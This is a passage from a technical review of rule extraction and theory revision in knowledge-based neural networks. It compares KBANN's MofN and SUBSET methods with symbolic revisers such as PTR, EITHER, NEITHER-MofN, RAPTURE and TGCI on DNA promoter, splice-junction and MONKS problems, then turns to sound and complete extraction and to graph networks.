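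Even a correct overall fidelity figure is limited evidence that the rules capture how a network works, because two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree. The MofN row for splice junctions implies that the networks were right on about 97 percent of their training sequences. A list of the correct answers would therefore have a fidelity of about 97 percent, higher than MofN's 93 percent, without containing any information about how the networks work.

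The last column is a better test of whether the rules describe the network, and the results are poor. The rules repeated 10 to 38 percent of the network's mistakes. The promoter problem has only two possible answers, so rules that disagree with a wrong network must be right. MofN's rules therefore gave the correct answer for nine out of ten training sequences that the network got wrong. The splice-junction problem has three categories, so some disagreements there may be different mistakes. SUBSET's rules repeated slightly more of the networks' mistakes than MofN's did, but matched the networks less often on everything else.

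These percentages come from few distinct cases. A promoter network trains on about 95 sequences, so an error rate of 3 to 6 percent means only three to six errors, probably on many of the same sequences from one network to the next. I would put little weight on the difference between 10 and 24 percent, and more on the fact that both are far below 50 percent.

The figures also cover only training sequences, which MofN had already used while extracting the rules. Fidelity on new sequences could well be lower. Towell and Shavlik found that MofN's rules were about as accurate as the networks on new sequences, but if the rules and the network are each right 92 percent of the time, they can still disagree on as many as 16 percent of cases.

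### Rules that are more accurate than their network

On splice junctions, MofN's rules made slightly fewer errors on new sequences than the networks they came from, though the difference was not statistically significant. In their 1991 paper, Towell and Shavlik mention earlier tests in which the rules were significantly more accurate than the networks on both problems. They then changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, the tendency to fit coincidences in the training examples. The networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the rules' advantage was no longer significant. In his thesis, Towell calls the result surprising, since one would expect a simplified copy to be worse than the original.

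SUBSET's rules were significantly less accurate than the networks on both problems, and only slightly more accurate on the training sequences than on new ones.

Towell and Shavlik's explanation is that extraction prunes the network. Many weak links can together activate a unit, as in the earlier minus-10 example. If the weights on those links reflect coincidences among the 106 sequences, the unit will sometimes activate for a new sequence that is not a promoter. MofN usually removes such links, so the extracted rule correctly does not fire for that sequence.

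Several observations support this account:

- The rules lost their advantage when the networks overfitted less.
- The gap between training and test accuracy was significantly smaller for MofN's rules than for the networks.
- Other researchers had already found that removing superfluous links from ordinary networks can improve their accuracy on new cases.

Towell and colleagues found the same pattern in splice-junction networks with five extra hidden units. The extracted rules were worse than the networks on training sequences but slightly better on new ones. This advantage could not come from the rules being more expressive, because a network can represent any M-of-N rule and many other functions.

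The promoter data may be especially prone to this. Koppel and colleagues found that 13 of the 106 sequences differ substantially from the rest. Cross-validation within the other 93 gave 99.2 percent accuracy, but training on those 93 and testing on the 13 gave less than 40 percent. A network that fits such sequences during training probably has to rely on details that do not generalize, and extraction tends to remove those details. Nobody seems to have checked whether the 13 are also the sequences on which the rules and the networks disagree.

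Pruning therefore exposes the conflict Zhou described between getting accurate rules and understanding a particular network. Many small coincidences can lead the network to wrongly classify a sequence as a promoter. The extracted rules leave those coincidences out, so a biologist who consults the rules to find out what went wrong will find none that applies.

A laboratory that keeps the rules and discards the network can ignore this conflict, but Towell and Shavlik say fidelity matters for two purposes: understanding the network and transferring its knowledge elsewhere.

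In theory revision, some changes to the rules come from training on the examples and others from extraction. The two kinds cannot be told apart in the final rules, so an expert who compares these with the old rules cannot safely attribute every change to the examples. This is a problem even if the network is thrown away.

### Are the revised theories larger?

Koppel and colleagues said that theories revised through a network tend to be significantly larger than the originals. Published sizes for the promoter theory allow a comparison between network methods and two programs that edit the rules directly, Koppel and colleagues' PTR and Ourston and Mooney's EITHER.

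| Promoter rules | Training examples | Clauses | Conditions | Clauses plus conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original theory | none | 14 | 83 | 97 |
| PTR | 20 | 11 | 39 | 50 |
| PTR | 80 | 11 | 32 | 43 |
| EITHER | 20 | – | – | 78 |
| EITHER | 80 | – | – | 106 |
| KBANN with MofN | 90 | 10 | 102 | 112 |
| KBANN with SUBSET | about 95 | 322 | 1,582 | 1,904 |

SUBSET's rule sets are too large to read, with about 19 times as many conditions as the original theory. On splice junctions, it turned a theory of 21 rules into 364 rules with 1,072 conditions. Limiting SUBSET to a readable number of rules does not solve the problem, because the abbreviated set of 36 rules that Towell and Shavlik printed for promoters was wrong on about a quarter of the training sequences.

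MofN's rules are harder to judge. In total they are only about 15 percent larger than the original theory, and EITHER's rules also end up larger than the original, although EITHER uses only ordinary logic. EITHER's theories grow from 78 clauses and conditions with 20 examples to 106 with 80. Baffes and Mooney (1993) explain why in *Symbolic Revision of Theories with M-of-N Rules*. Promoters tolerate a few mismatches, and a program limited to ordinary clauses needs a separate rule for each combination of nucleotides that may be missing. More promoters bring more combinations, so some of the growth comes from the task, regardless of the revision method.

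Comparing MofN's rules with the full original, however, understates how many conditions MofN added. Of the original's 83 conditions, 38 belong to the four clauses for *conformation*, which Towell and Shavlik's network learned to disregard and which are missing from the rules they published. The other ten clauses have 45 conditions. If the networks in cross-validation mostly dropped *conformation* too, as seems likely, MofN kept the number of clauses at ten but more than doubled the number of conditions, from 45 to 102. PTR also always deletes *conformation*, but its remaining clauses are shorter than the experts'.

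MofN's rules average 102 conditions in 10 clauses, or about ten per clause. Towell and Shavlik describe its rules as only slightly longer than SUBSET's and well within the limits of human comprehension, citing George Miller's paper on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two". But SUBSET's promoter rules average about five conditions, so ten is hard to call slightly longer, and it is above Miller's range of five to nine.

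All these counts use the numerical rules as written. Towell and Shavlik counted MofN's rules before the final simplification step and say they ignored the extra rules and repeated conditions this step can produce. They also note that the rules can be rewritten as ordinary clauses, "at a great increase in the number of rules", but do not say how great. The *minus-35* rule with the group TTGAT gives some idea of the increase, since it is written as one rule but lists 13 nucleotides in three weighted groups.

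Writing this rule in ordinary clauses requires listing every combination that is sure to exceed the threshold of 10. Each match with TTGAT contributes 4.0, so three matches give 12. The two remaining positions can each subtract 1.5, which would reduce the total to 9, so at least one of them must hold a nucleotide that subtracts nothing. There are ten ways to choose the three matches and two ways to choose the position that must not subtract, which makes 20 clauses. Another nine cover sequences that have only two matches with TTGAT but make up the difference from the second group, TCC. The rule can't be written in fewer than these 29 clauses without new intermediate terms.

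Those 29 clauses contain 132 conditions, even with negated conditions allowed. One numerical rule written in the experts' notation is therefore larger than their entire original theory. Several of the other published rules have a similar form, so expanding all the rules would probably produce hundreds of conditions.

Baffes and Mooney provide the cleanest evidence that the notation matters, because they changed the notation and kept the method. Their program NEITHER, a faster successor to EITHER, edits rules directly. They ran it on the promoter theory once with ordinary clauses only and once allowing it to raise or lower a rule's threshold, so that "all six of these" could become "at least five of these six". The theories it produced with thresholds were smaller than those without, and slightly smaller than the original. They contrast this with KBANN, whose promoter theories have more conditions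 than the original.

The size of a theory also doesn't fully measure how readable it is. RAPTURE, a program by Mahoney and Mooney, attaches a certainty factor to every rule and adjusts these factors by training. According to Koppel and colleagues, the program leaves the size of the theory unchanged. But someone reading the revised theory has to take account of all the numbers. Koppel and colleagues call a size comparison with numerical rules "impossible" for this reason, although they then make one.

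The criticism of MofN therefore holds by a modest margin if one counts the rules as written, and by a very large margin if one counts the ordinary clauses they expand into. The first count is closer to the effort of reading the rules, but the second is more relevant to an expert who wants to compare them with the original clauses, which were in ordinary form.

### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct rules for promoters and splice junctions, so the extracted rules can't be checked against them. Towell and Shavlik therefore used the MONKS problems, a pair of artificial tasks for which the correct rules are known. Each case is a figure described by one of 432 combinations of six features, such as head shape, jacket color and whether it is smiling.

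In the first problem, a case is a "monk" if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. Expressing this takes four short clauses, three of them for the three possible shapes. In the second, a case is a monk if exactly two of six conditions, such as a round head, a smile or a red jacket, hold. Expressing this takes 15 ordinary rules of six conditions each, one for every pair, but only one rule with M-of-N conditions, which requires at least two of the six and not at least three.

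The second problem is much harder to learn. When Sebastian Thrun and colleagues compared learning programs on these tasks in 1991, the programs averaged 88.8 percent on the first problem and 76.3 percent on the second. Only four of 25 programs had a perfect score on the second.

Towell and Shavlik deliberately damaged the correct theories and used KBANN to repair them. In every rule, they deleted conditions, added unnecessary ones, or swapped a correct condition for an unnecessary one. They also negated conditions for the first problem, and for the second they changed the number of conditions required to exactly one, three, four or five, or to a minimum with no upper limit. This gave five damaged versions of the first theory and 15 of the second.

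For each version, the researchers trained a network on a small share of the 432 cases until it classified all its training cases correctly. They then extracted rules with both methods and tested the network and both rule sets on all 432 cases. If any of the three made a mistake, they started again with a fresh copy of the network and a slightly larger training set. They repeated the procedure 25 times and recorded how many training cases each of the three needed to classify all 432 correctly.

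In all but one of the plotted comparisons, MofN's rules became perfect with fewer examples than the network needed. When the rules were right and the network was not, the network had learned its training examples perfectly, and weak links were causing its mistakes on the others. This is better evidence for the pruning explanation than the DNA results, because here one can check every possible case. SUBSET usually needed more examples than the network, but on several problems it needed fewer. With one damaged version of the first theory, it never found correct rules, although the network reliably learned the task from half of the cases.

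MofN also recovered the exact form of the correct theory for 12 of the 20 versions, which was most of those the network could learn. For the first problem, it returned the original rules for four of the five damaged versions and added several useless conditions for the fifth. For the second problem, the network learned the task for eight of the 15 versions, and MofN returned the correct rules for all eight.

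These results are encouraging, because rules can classify every case correctly without being the ones experts would recognize. But the test favors KBANN in two ways. Both theories are short when written with M-of-N conditions, the form MofN looks for. Towell and Shavlik also kept enlarging the training set until performance was perfect on all 432 cases. A user with a real problem cannot do this, because they don't have the correct answers for cases outside the training set.

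The network could not even learn its training examples with the other seven versions of the second theory. Replacing a single correct condition with an unnecessary one was enough to cause this. The network also failed when the theory required exactly four or five conditions, and when it set a minimum with no maximum. Taken literally, these descriptions cover at least eight of the 15 versions, so one of them must be slightly too broad. Towell and Shavlik considered none of the damage particularly severe.

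The researchers had hoped that a network given a misleading theory would effectively forget it and learn from scratch. But for these seven versions, starting from an approximately correct theory worked worse than starting with none. An ordinary network with random starting weights reliably learned the second problem from 47 percent of the cases. The researchers concluded that the KBANN networks had become stuck in local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the error although a much better solution exists elsewhere.

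The reason may be simpler for the versions with no maximum. KBANN can translate "at least two of these six" into a single unit, but no single unit can compute "exactly two", whatever its weights. Making a condition true would have to raise the unit's net input when one other condition holds, to switch the unit on, and lower it when two others hold, to switch the unit off. A fixed weight can only change the net input in one direction. If KBANN did build the network this way, the network lacked a unit for "at least three". More training could not have supplied one, but adding hidden units, as TopGen does, might have.

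Both extraction methods rarely produced correct rules when the network had not learned the task. The user would have some warning, because the network still misclassifies training examples. With real data the warning is harder to interpret, since a few persistent training errors could also come from mislabelled examples or from unusual cases like the 13 odd sequences in the promoter data.

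## Revising the rules without leaving logic

A program can also correct a rule base by editing its clauses, without turning it into a neural network. The rules stay readable throughout, but the changes are coarser than those training can make.

### Four edits

A set of propositional rules can be edited in four ways: adding a clause, deleting a clause, adding a condition to a clause, or deleting a condition from one. Adding a clause or deleting a condition lets a conclusion hold in more cases, and the other two edits restrict it to fewer. If another rule requires that conclusion to be false, the edit has the opposite effect on that rule's own conclusion. For example, the full stock theory contains the clause "product-liability if popular-product and unsafe-packaging". Deleting *unsafe-packaging* would make *product-liability* true more often and *buy-stock* true less often.

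The difficulty is choosing which edits to make. EITHER, the program by Ourston and Mooney, starts by listing every way to repair the rules for each example they get wrong. Baffes and Mooney illustrate this with a conclusion that requires two intermediate conclusions, each with two alternative clauses. One misclassified example has four possible repairs, which delete between two and four conditions. With ten intermediate conclusions instead of two, a single example could have 1,024 repairs.

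EITHER then selects repairs one at a time, weighing the number of examples each one fixes against its size and the new errors it causes. If a repair causes new errors, EITHER uses ID3, a decision-tree learner, to find a new clause or extra conditions. *A Multistrategy Approach to Theory Refinement* (Mooney and Ourston, 1994) states that the revised theory is guaranteed to agree with all the training examples. But the search can take exponential time, and EITHER cannot handle theories with negated intermediate conclusions, such as the stock theory.

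### How PTR locates a faulty rule

PTR (Probabilistic Theory Revision), the method of Koppel and colleagues, avoids the list of repairs. It gives each clause and condition a weight between 0 and 1, which represents the user's confidence that it needs no repair. Unlike the weights in KBANN, which determine how much a condition counts, these weights only help to find mistakes, and the final rules contain no numbers.

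PTR treats the rules as a graph that links each conclusion to its clauses and each clause to its conditions. For every example, it works upward from the facts and calculates what the paper calls the flow of the proof. This is roughly the probability that the correct theory, whatever it is, would derive the conclusion. The calculation is equivalent to three formulas, where p is an element's weight and q is the probability that a condition is true:

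condition: 1 − p(1 − q)

clause: p × (product of the values of its conditions)

conclusion: 1 − (product of 1 − the value of each of its clauses)

A true condition has a value of 1, while a false one has a value of 1 − p because the proof could still succeed if the condition did not belong in the clause.

The stock of the company with unsafe packaging and a new market was worth buying, although the rules advise against it. Suppose, for illustration, that the two clauses for *increased-demand* and their four conditions all have weights of 0.8, which are not the paper's values, and that everything else is certain. The company meets neither condition of the established-market clause, so that clause has a value of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. It fails only the *superior-flavor* condition of the new-market clause, which has a value of 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.16. The flow for *increased-demand*, and so for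 *buy-stock*, is 1 − (1 − 0.032) × (1 − 0.16), or about 0.19.

Since the correct answer is "buy", PTR replaces 0.19 with a value close to 1 (0.99 in the experiments). It then works back down the graph and recalculates how likely each element is to be correct, given that answer.

| Element | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| *superior-flavor* in the new-market clause | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| *popular-product* and *established-market*, each | 0.80 | 0.69 |
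| the established-market clause as a whole | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| the new-market clause as a whole | 0.80 | 0.96 |

*Superior-flavor* loses most because deleting it alone would correct the answer. Blaming the other clause would require two mistakes in the same place.

Koppel and colleagues prove that these updates are exact conditional probabilities if the theory's only errors are unneeded elements, those errors are independent, and no element feeds into more than one place. Otherwise, the updates are approximations. The sweep up and down resembles backpropagation, and the computation it requires also grows in proportion to the size of the theory. But PTR's weights can change sharply after one example, since they are used only to identify the faulty element.

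When an element's weight falls below a threshold, initially 0.1 in the stock example, PTR repairs that element. If errors remain after a full pass through the examples, PTR raises the threshold. PTR provably ends with every training example classified correctly if the theory has a single final conclusion, no element both helps and hinders that conclusion, and the parts marked as certain do not already contradict an example.

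### Two edits to the stock rules

The paper follows PTR through six companies.

| Company | True facts | Correct answer | Original rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | popular product, unsafe packaging, established market | don't buy | don't buy |
| 2 | unsafe packaging, new market | buy | don't buy |
| 3 | popular product, established market, celebrity endorsement | buy | buy |
| 4 | popular product, established market, superior flavor | don't buy | buy |
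| 5 | popular product, established market, ecologically correct | don't buy | buy |
| 6 | new market, celebrity endorsement | buy | don't buy |

PTR processes companies 2, 4 and 5 first. The established-market clause causes the wrong advice on companies 4 and 5, and its weight falls below 0.1.

To choose a repair, PTR calculates the flow for each company twice, once with the clause certain and once with it deleted. For a company worth buying, it divides the first result by the second. For the others, it subtracts each flow from 1 before dividing. A ratio above 2 means the clause is necessary for that company, and a ratio below ½ means the clause is harmful. Company 3 has a ratio of 136.1, companies 4 and 5 have 0.1, and the rest are between 0.8 and 1.

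If no company needed the clause, PTR would delete it. Company 3 needs it, so the program calls ID3 to find a feature that separates company 3 from companies 4 and 5. ID3 returns *celebrity-endorsement*, and PTR adds it as a third condition.

Companies 2 and 6 are still wrong. After three more examples, the weight of *superior-flavor* in the new-market clause falls below the threshold. No company needs that condition, so PTR deletes it. The two clauses for *increased-demand* are now:

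- increased-demand if popular-product and established-market and celebrity-endorsement
- increased-demand if new-market

The revised theory gets all six companies right, and its other two clauses are unchanged. The six companies no longer test the product-liability clause, because company 1 lacks a celebrity endorsement and would fail anyway. A program that learned only from these examples would not need that clause to fit them. PTR keeps it because no example counts against it.

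An expert can see both edits and object to either, but that does not make the edits well supported. *Celebrity-endorsement* entered the theory because of three companies, and requiring that the product be neither superior in flavor nor ecologically correct would have separated those companies equally well.

### Radicality

Koppel and colleagues define the best revision as the most probable one that fits the examples. They call the corresponding measure of distance from the original theory its radicality:

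radicality = Σ −ln p (unchanged elements) + Σ −ln(1 − p) (changed elements)

Changing an element therefore adds ln[p / (1 − p)] to the total. This is 1.4 for a weight of 0.8, 4.6 for a weight of 0.99 and infinite for a weight of 1. With the illustrative weights above, deleting *superior-flavor* to correct company 2 would add 1.4, and deleting both conditions from the established-market clause would add 2.8.

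If the expert provides no weights, PTR estimates the share of cases that each element directly affects and makes the penalty for changing the element proportional to that share. The penalty is therefore four times as large for an element that affects 40 percent of cases, which gets a weight of about 0.996, as for one that affects 10 percent, which gets about 0.8. This discourages edits near the top of the theory, which are short to write but affect many answers.

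Radicality counts the places where a theory changes, so adding ten conditions at one place raises it no more than adding one. The researchers defend this by arguing that an expert who forgot an intermediate conclusion made one mistake, however long its definition is. But a revision with low radicality can still contain a large block of unfamiliar rules.

To test PTR on theories deeper than the promoter rules, the researchers wrote an artificial theory of 51 clauses with four levels and many negated conclusions. They introduced up to 15 errors into it and trained PTR on up to 100 examples.

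| Errors introduced | Accuracy before revision | Radicality of restoring the correct theory | Average repairs by PTR, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 64.5% | 17.5 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 60.5% | 22.7 | 7.6 |
| 12 | 60% | 27.2 | 8.3 |
| 15 | 54.5% | 33.6 | 10.4 |

PTR's revisions were always less radical, on average, than restoring the correct theory would have been. By PTR's own standard this is better than restoring the theory, but it left some errors in place. When a theory had three errors, all extra clauses, PTR usually deleted one and then classified every training and test example correctly. The other two affected no training example, so PTR left them in. An expert who reads the revised theory therefore can't assume that an unchanged clause has passed a test.

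PTR was also fast. On average, it processed at most four times as many examples as the training set contained, while backpropagation usually needs hundreds of passes. Lowering the initial weights of the faulty elements made it faster and more accurate. The researchers knew which elements were faulty because they had introduced the errors themselves, and a real expert's suspicions would be less reliable.

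### KBANN's lead on promoters

Direct editing did less well on the promoter problem. Towell and Shavlik found that the rules MofN extracted from KBANN networks were significantly more accurate on new sequences than EITHER's. They also beat those of two other rule learners, C4.5 and LINUS, which gives C4.5 the experts' conclusions as extra facts. But Towell and Shavlik took EITHER's results from Ourston's thesis rather than running the program themselves. They could not include EITHER in the splice-junction comparison because the splice-junction theory contains negation. MofN's rules were statistically indistinguishable from those of C4.5 and LINUS on that problem, so KBANN's lead over symbolic methods in this study comes from promoters alone.

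One of EITHER's revised theories helps to explain the result. Donoho and Rendell, in *Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories*, reproduced EITHER's behavior by running its successor NEITHER without M-of-N rules on 80 promoter sequences. The program made *minus-10* and *conformation* always true, effectively removing them, and gave *minus-35* six short clauses. One of these requires a G at position −34 and a T at −12 that had belonged to the minus-10 rules. Another requires the same G and an A at −44 that had belonged to the conformation rules.

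Every step of this revision was in plain logic, but the resulting rules no longer mean what their labels suggest. According to Mooney's *Automated Knowledge-Base Refinement*, one advantage of refining an existing theory is that the result "maintains the intermediate terms and explanatory structure" of the original. The revised theory here keeps the terms, but *minus-35* no longer describes a single region of DNA. Editing the rules directly makes such a change easy to see but does not prevent it.

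Strict clauses cause the trouble because EITHER needs a separate clause for each combination of missing nucleotides. PTR was more accurate than EITHER as the training set grew, mainly because it always deleted *conformation*, but it also needs a separate clause for each combination.

### How much of the success is learning?

Koppel and colleagues attributed KBANN's success to this difference in notation. Their evidence was PTR*, the ranking of promoter sequences described earlier, which uses only the upward half of PTR's calculation and never updates a weight. It was 94.3 percent accurate, better than any of the compared methods after training on 90 examples. They concluded that the success of KBANN and RAPTURE, another numerical method, was "not a consequence of learning from examples".

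The weak point is the cutoff in the middle of the list. In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, Ortega notes that a closely related scoring method by the same group sets its threshold using the scores of all the examples and the proportion of promoters among them. Someone with a single new sequence would have neither. If 100 of 10,000 sequences were promoters, a cutoff at the halfway point would produce at least 4,900 false alarms.

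The ranking itself uses no such knowledge, however, and its 47 highest sequences are all promoters and its 47 lowest are all non-promoters. Calling only the top 42 sequences promoters would therefore miss 11 promoters, and calling the top 64 promoters would include 11 false ones. Accuracy would still be about 90 percent in both cases. Someone who estimated the share of promoters at anywhere from 40 to 60 percent would thus do nearly as well as someone who knew the exact figure.

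Ortega tested the same idea with simpler rules. He removed *conformation* and allowed each binding-site clause to miss a fixed number of its conditions.

| Conditions each clause may miss | Promoters missed, of 53 | Non-promoters accepted, of 53 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 0 | 53.8% |
| 1 | 28 | 0 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 93.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 16 | 84.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 44 | 58.5% |

Two is clearly the best number, but seeing that requires knowing the correct answers. Ortega also tried all 388,800 combinations of separate thresholds for the eight clauses. Their average accuracy was 76.5 percent, and only about one in 75 reached 93.4 percent. The best 12 reached 97.2 percent.

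He then had a program choose the number of permitted misses from training examples and tested the result on other sequences. It was right 88.7 percent of the time with ten training examples and 92.5 percent with 85. The best theory-revision systems reached about 93 percent.

Learning is therefore necessary, but choosing one number from ten examples achieves most of what these systems do. Koppel and colleagues were right that tolerance for near misses accounts for most of KBANN's accuracy on promoters, but wrong that learning plays no part. Ortega's rules count every condition equally and perform almost as well, which also weakens Towell and Shavlik's argument that KBANN owes its lead to fine adjustments. Most of the detailed changes that training makes to a promoter network are probably unnecessary for its accuracy, but a biologist reading the extracted rules has to interpret all the changes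 that survive extraction.

### Tolerance without a neural network

If rules mainly need tolerance, a symbolic program can provide it too. Baffes and Mooney's NEITHER-MofN adds two edits to NEITHER's usual four, raising a threshold and lowering one. In the earlier minus-10 example, training changed "all three nucleotides" to "any two" by lowering a bias. NEITHER-MofN can make the same change in a single edit and list that edit.

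The program finds one repair for each misclassified example, rather than every possible repair, in time proportional to the size of the theory. When the rules are too strict, it tries lowering a threshold before deleting a condition, because lowering a threshold usually lets in more examples. If the change causes new errors, it tries a narrower repair, and it learns new rules only as a last resort.

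With 90 promoter examples, NEITHER-MofN trained in 5.5 seconds, compared with 156 seconds for EITHER and 299 for an ordinary neural network. It was significantly more accurate than EITHER and about as accurate as KBANN, though the KBANN results came from different splits of the data. NEITHER-MofN was also significantly more accurate than NEITHER without threshold changes, which searches for repairs in the same way. This is good evidence that the threshold changes, and not only the new search, improved accuracy.

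Donoho and Rendell used NEITHER-MofN to obtain a theory with nine rules, which would expand into 30 ordinary clauses. This theory is much easier to compare with the original than EITHER's version is, since most of the new rules are old clauses with a lower threshold. But it also mixes the two binding sites. One *minus-10* rule requires any two of four nucleotides, and one of the four is the G at position −34, which is in the other site.

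*Combining Connectionist and Symbolic Learning to Refine Certainty-Factor Rule Bases* (Mahoney and Mooney, 1993) describes RAPTURE, a more numerical program that trains certainty factors with a modified form of backpropagation. Two pieces of positive evidence with factors x and y combine to give x + y − xy, so the combined factor grows as evidence accumulates but never exceeds 1. Each adjustable link in the network corresponds to one rule, and its weight is that rule's certainty factor. Users can therefore read the revised rules directly from the network, without an extraction step that could simplify or distort them.

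However, the promoter rules were strict clauses without certainty factors, so Mahoney and Mooney split each clause into one-condition rules before training. For example, the minus-10 clause with three nucleotides became three rules, each with a factor of 0.536. One match gives *minus-10* a certainty of 0.54, two give 0.78 and all three give 0.90.

This provides the necessary tolerance but removes the clause boundaries before training begins. The conditions from all four minus-10 clauses now contribute to the same total, and the new rules don't show which ones the experts had grouped together. RAPTURE loses nothing in converting between rules and network, but the promoter rules it started with had already been changed from the experts' originals.

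RAPTURE was significantly more accurate on promoters than every other method in the study except KBANN, for which the researchers could not run a statistical test. It needed no new rules for this problem, but when changing the factors is not enough, it can add links from facts directly to final conclusions. It cannot add intermediate conclusions, which may be why an ordinary neural network sometimes beat it on a rule base for diagnosing infections.

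### Too little structure or too much?

Donoho and Rendell criticize KBANN for almost the opposite reason to Koppel and colleagues. They regard the change from logic to numbers as KBANN's "real source of power" and object to how closely the network follows the original theory. Training makes many small changes to a fixed arrangement of units, so it is unlikely to produce a fundamentally different arrangement. They make the same complaint about NEITHER-MofN. In their view, a theory can contain useful parts in a poor overall structure, like a badly designed program with working subroutines.

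TGCI (theory-guided constructive induction) keeps the parts of the theory but discards their arrangement. It scores how well an example matches each part. A true condition scores 1 and a false one −1. An AND takes the average of its parts, an OR takes the highest score, and a NOT reverses the sign. A minus-35 clause with four of its five nucleotides present therefore scores (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. C4.5 then builds a decision tree from these scores and can use or ignore any of them.

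TGCI was more accurate than KBANN and NEITHER-MofN on promoters, except with the smallest training sets. Its advantage over NEITHER-MofN was highly significant with 48 or more examples. The comparison with KBANN is less certain because the KBANN results came from an earlier publication and had no published confidence intervals. On splice junctions, TGCI was slightly less accurate than KBANN with small training sets and about equal with more than 200 examples. Donoho and Rendell suggest that individually weighted conditions helped KBANN there.

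Promoters may also suit TGCI unusually well. The researchers altered the promoter sequences to vary how closely they matched the theory, then compared TGCI with C4.5 alone. The scores helped most when the match was about as good as in the real data. With a very close match, C4.5 found the patterns by itself, and with a very poor one, the theory helped neither program.

The two complaints about KBANN concern different kinds of structure. KBANN largely keeps the pattern of dependence, since *promoter* still depends on *contact*, and *contact* on the two binding sites. Donoho and Rendell find this pattern too rigid. KBANN loses the identity of the clauses, which is much of the structure that Koppel and colleagues wanted to preserve. Each clause still has its own unit, but training can change which nucleotides the unit responds to and how many it requires. The unit's place in the network may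 then be all that still connects it to the expert's rule.

TGCI does the reverse. Its tree can ignore *contact*, but every score in the tree refers to a part of the theory exactly as the experts wrote it. When Donoho and Rendell let the program add and drop conditions within clauses, its accuracy on promoters fell. They suspect that KBANN and NEITHER-MofN lose some of the experts' knowledge in the same way, by revising clauses that were more useful unchanged.

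## Later methods that aim at an exact reading

Rules extracted from a KBANN network only approximate it. Programs that edit clauses directly avoid this problem because they never build a network. Later researchers have tried to keep the network but remove the approximation. Some prove that the rules they extract hold for the network on every input. Others restrict the network so that its weights can be read as a formula, or calculate the weights from a program.

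*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from trained models and 117 for injecting it. These totals give little indication of how many methods complete the round trip from rules to network and back, because the review classifies extraction and injection separately and defines injection broadly, as getting a model to follow symbolic knowledge. A model can follow a rule without having any unit that represents it, which leaves no obvious place to look for the revised rule.

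### Soundness and completeness

A set of rules is sound for a network if the network reaches every conclusion that the rules reach. It is complete if the rules reach every conclusion that the network reaches. In symbols, where D is a set of facts:

sound: rules(D) ⊆ network(D) for every D

complete: network(D) ⊆ rules(D) for every D

Rules that are both sound and complete are equivalent to the network. Fidelity is an average over a sample of cases, so rules can have a fidelity of 99 percent and still be neither sound nor complete.

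The trained minus-10 unit from earlier has weights of 4.5, 4.2 and 3.1 for its three nucleotides, a bias of 7, and many added links with weights of 0.1. The rule "any two of the three" is sound for this unit, because the weakest pair contributes 7.3 and no other link can lower that. The rule is not complete, because the T at position −12 and any 26 of the weakly linked nucleotides also activate the unit. A single added link with a weight of −0.4 would make the rule unsound, since the total for the weakest pair could then fall to 6.9, below the bias.

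Neither soundness nor completeness is very useful alone. An empty rule set is sound for every network, and a rule that classifies every sequence as a promoter is complete for every promoter network.

CILP came with a proof that the network it builds agrees with the original rules. One of its developers later worked on a proof that the rules extracted from a trained network agree with the network. In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) put the possible inputs in a partial order to shorten the search for rules. In the simplest case, each condition can only help a conclusion. If two true conditions are enough to activate the output, adding a third cannot deactivate it, so the program need not test the larger set. If a set is not enough, none of its subsets is either, so the program can skip those too.

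The search finds rules that are both sound and complete for networks that the researchers call regular. Other networks contain regular parts, so the program extracts rules from each part and combines them. The combined rules are still sound, but completeness must be sacrificed, according to D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay's 1998 technical report, also called *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*. This is probably the same problem that weakened Gallant's method, which analyzed units separately and missed conclusions that depend on how the units vary together.

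An exact set of rules always exists if the inputs are true-or-false facts, since one can write a separate rule for every possible input. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, compares the result to a giant lookup table. For the promoter problem it would have to cover about 2 × 10³⁴ sequences. Odense separates three sources of error in extracted rules:

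- Compression error comes from treating continuous activations as true or false.
- Structural error comes from the extraction program, which may search only for rules of a certain form or miss the best one.
- Complexity error comes from insisting that the rules be short.

A better program can reduce the first two, but the third depends on the network, because some networks may have no short and accurate description. When Odense extracted M-of-N rules from a variety of deep networks, generally only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. Errors also build up when the rules for one layer use the conclusions of the layer below. A proof that the rules are sound therefore doesn't show that anyone can read them.

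One way to shorten exact rules is to let them use definitions that the expert already accepts. *Increased-demand* could then appear in an extracted rule even if the extraction program looked only at the network's inputs and outputs, because the expert would have supplied the name again. *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks* finds that such background knowledge often gives simpler rules that still match the network perfectly. However, the smallest rule set is then no longer unique, even for rules without negation, so the choice between equally good rule sets becomes more arbitrary.

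### Rules with variables from graph networks

Much of the recent work on sound rules concerns graph neural networks. These networks take as input a knowledge graph, which is a collection of facts about things and their relations, such as "Ann advises Bob". The network stores a list of numbers for each thing. Each layer updates that list using the thing's own numbers and the sum, mean or maximum of its neighbors' numbers.

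The same weights apply everywhere in the graph, so a rule read from them can contain variables, as in "S(x, y) if R(x, y)". KBANN's rules have no variables, so the splice-junction theory needed a separate definition of Y for every position.

Checking a rule against a network is hard in general, as Wurm's result showed, but it is easy if no weight is negative and the network combines neighbors by sum or maximum, because adding facts then never lowers an output. To check "S(x, y) if R(x, y)", we test the network on a graph that contains only R(a, b), and on another that contains only R(a, a) to cover the case where x and y are the same. If the network derives S from both, the rule holds for every graph, because any graph that meets the condition contains one of these two. If it fails to derive S from one of them, that graph is a counterexample.

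*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) proves that every monotonic max-sum GNN is equivalent to a program in Datalog, a language of rules with variables, extended with conditions that two things are different. Conversely, every Datalog program whose rules have a tree-like shape and none of those conditions is equivalent to a network that uses only the maximum. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) extends the soundness check to networks that pass their output to a separate function for scoring possible facts.

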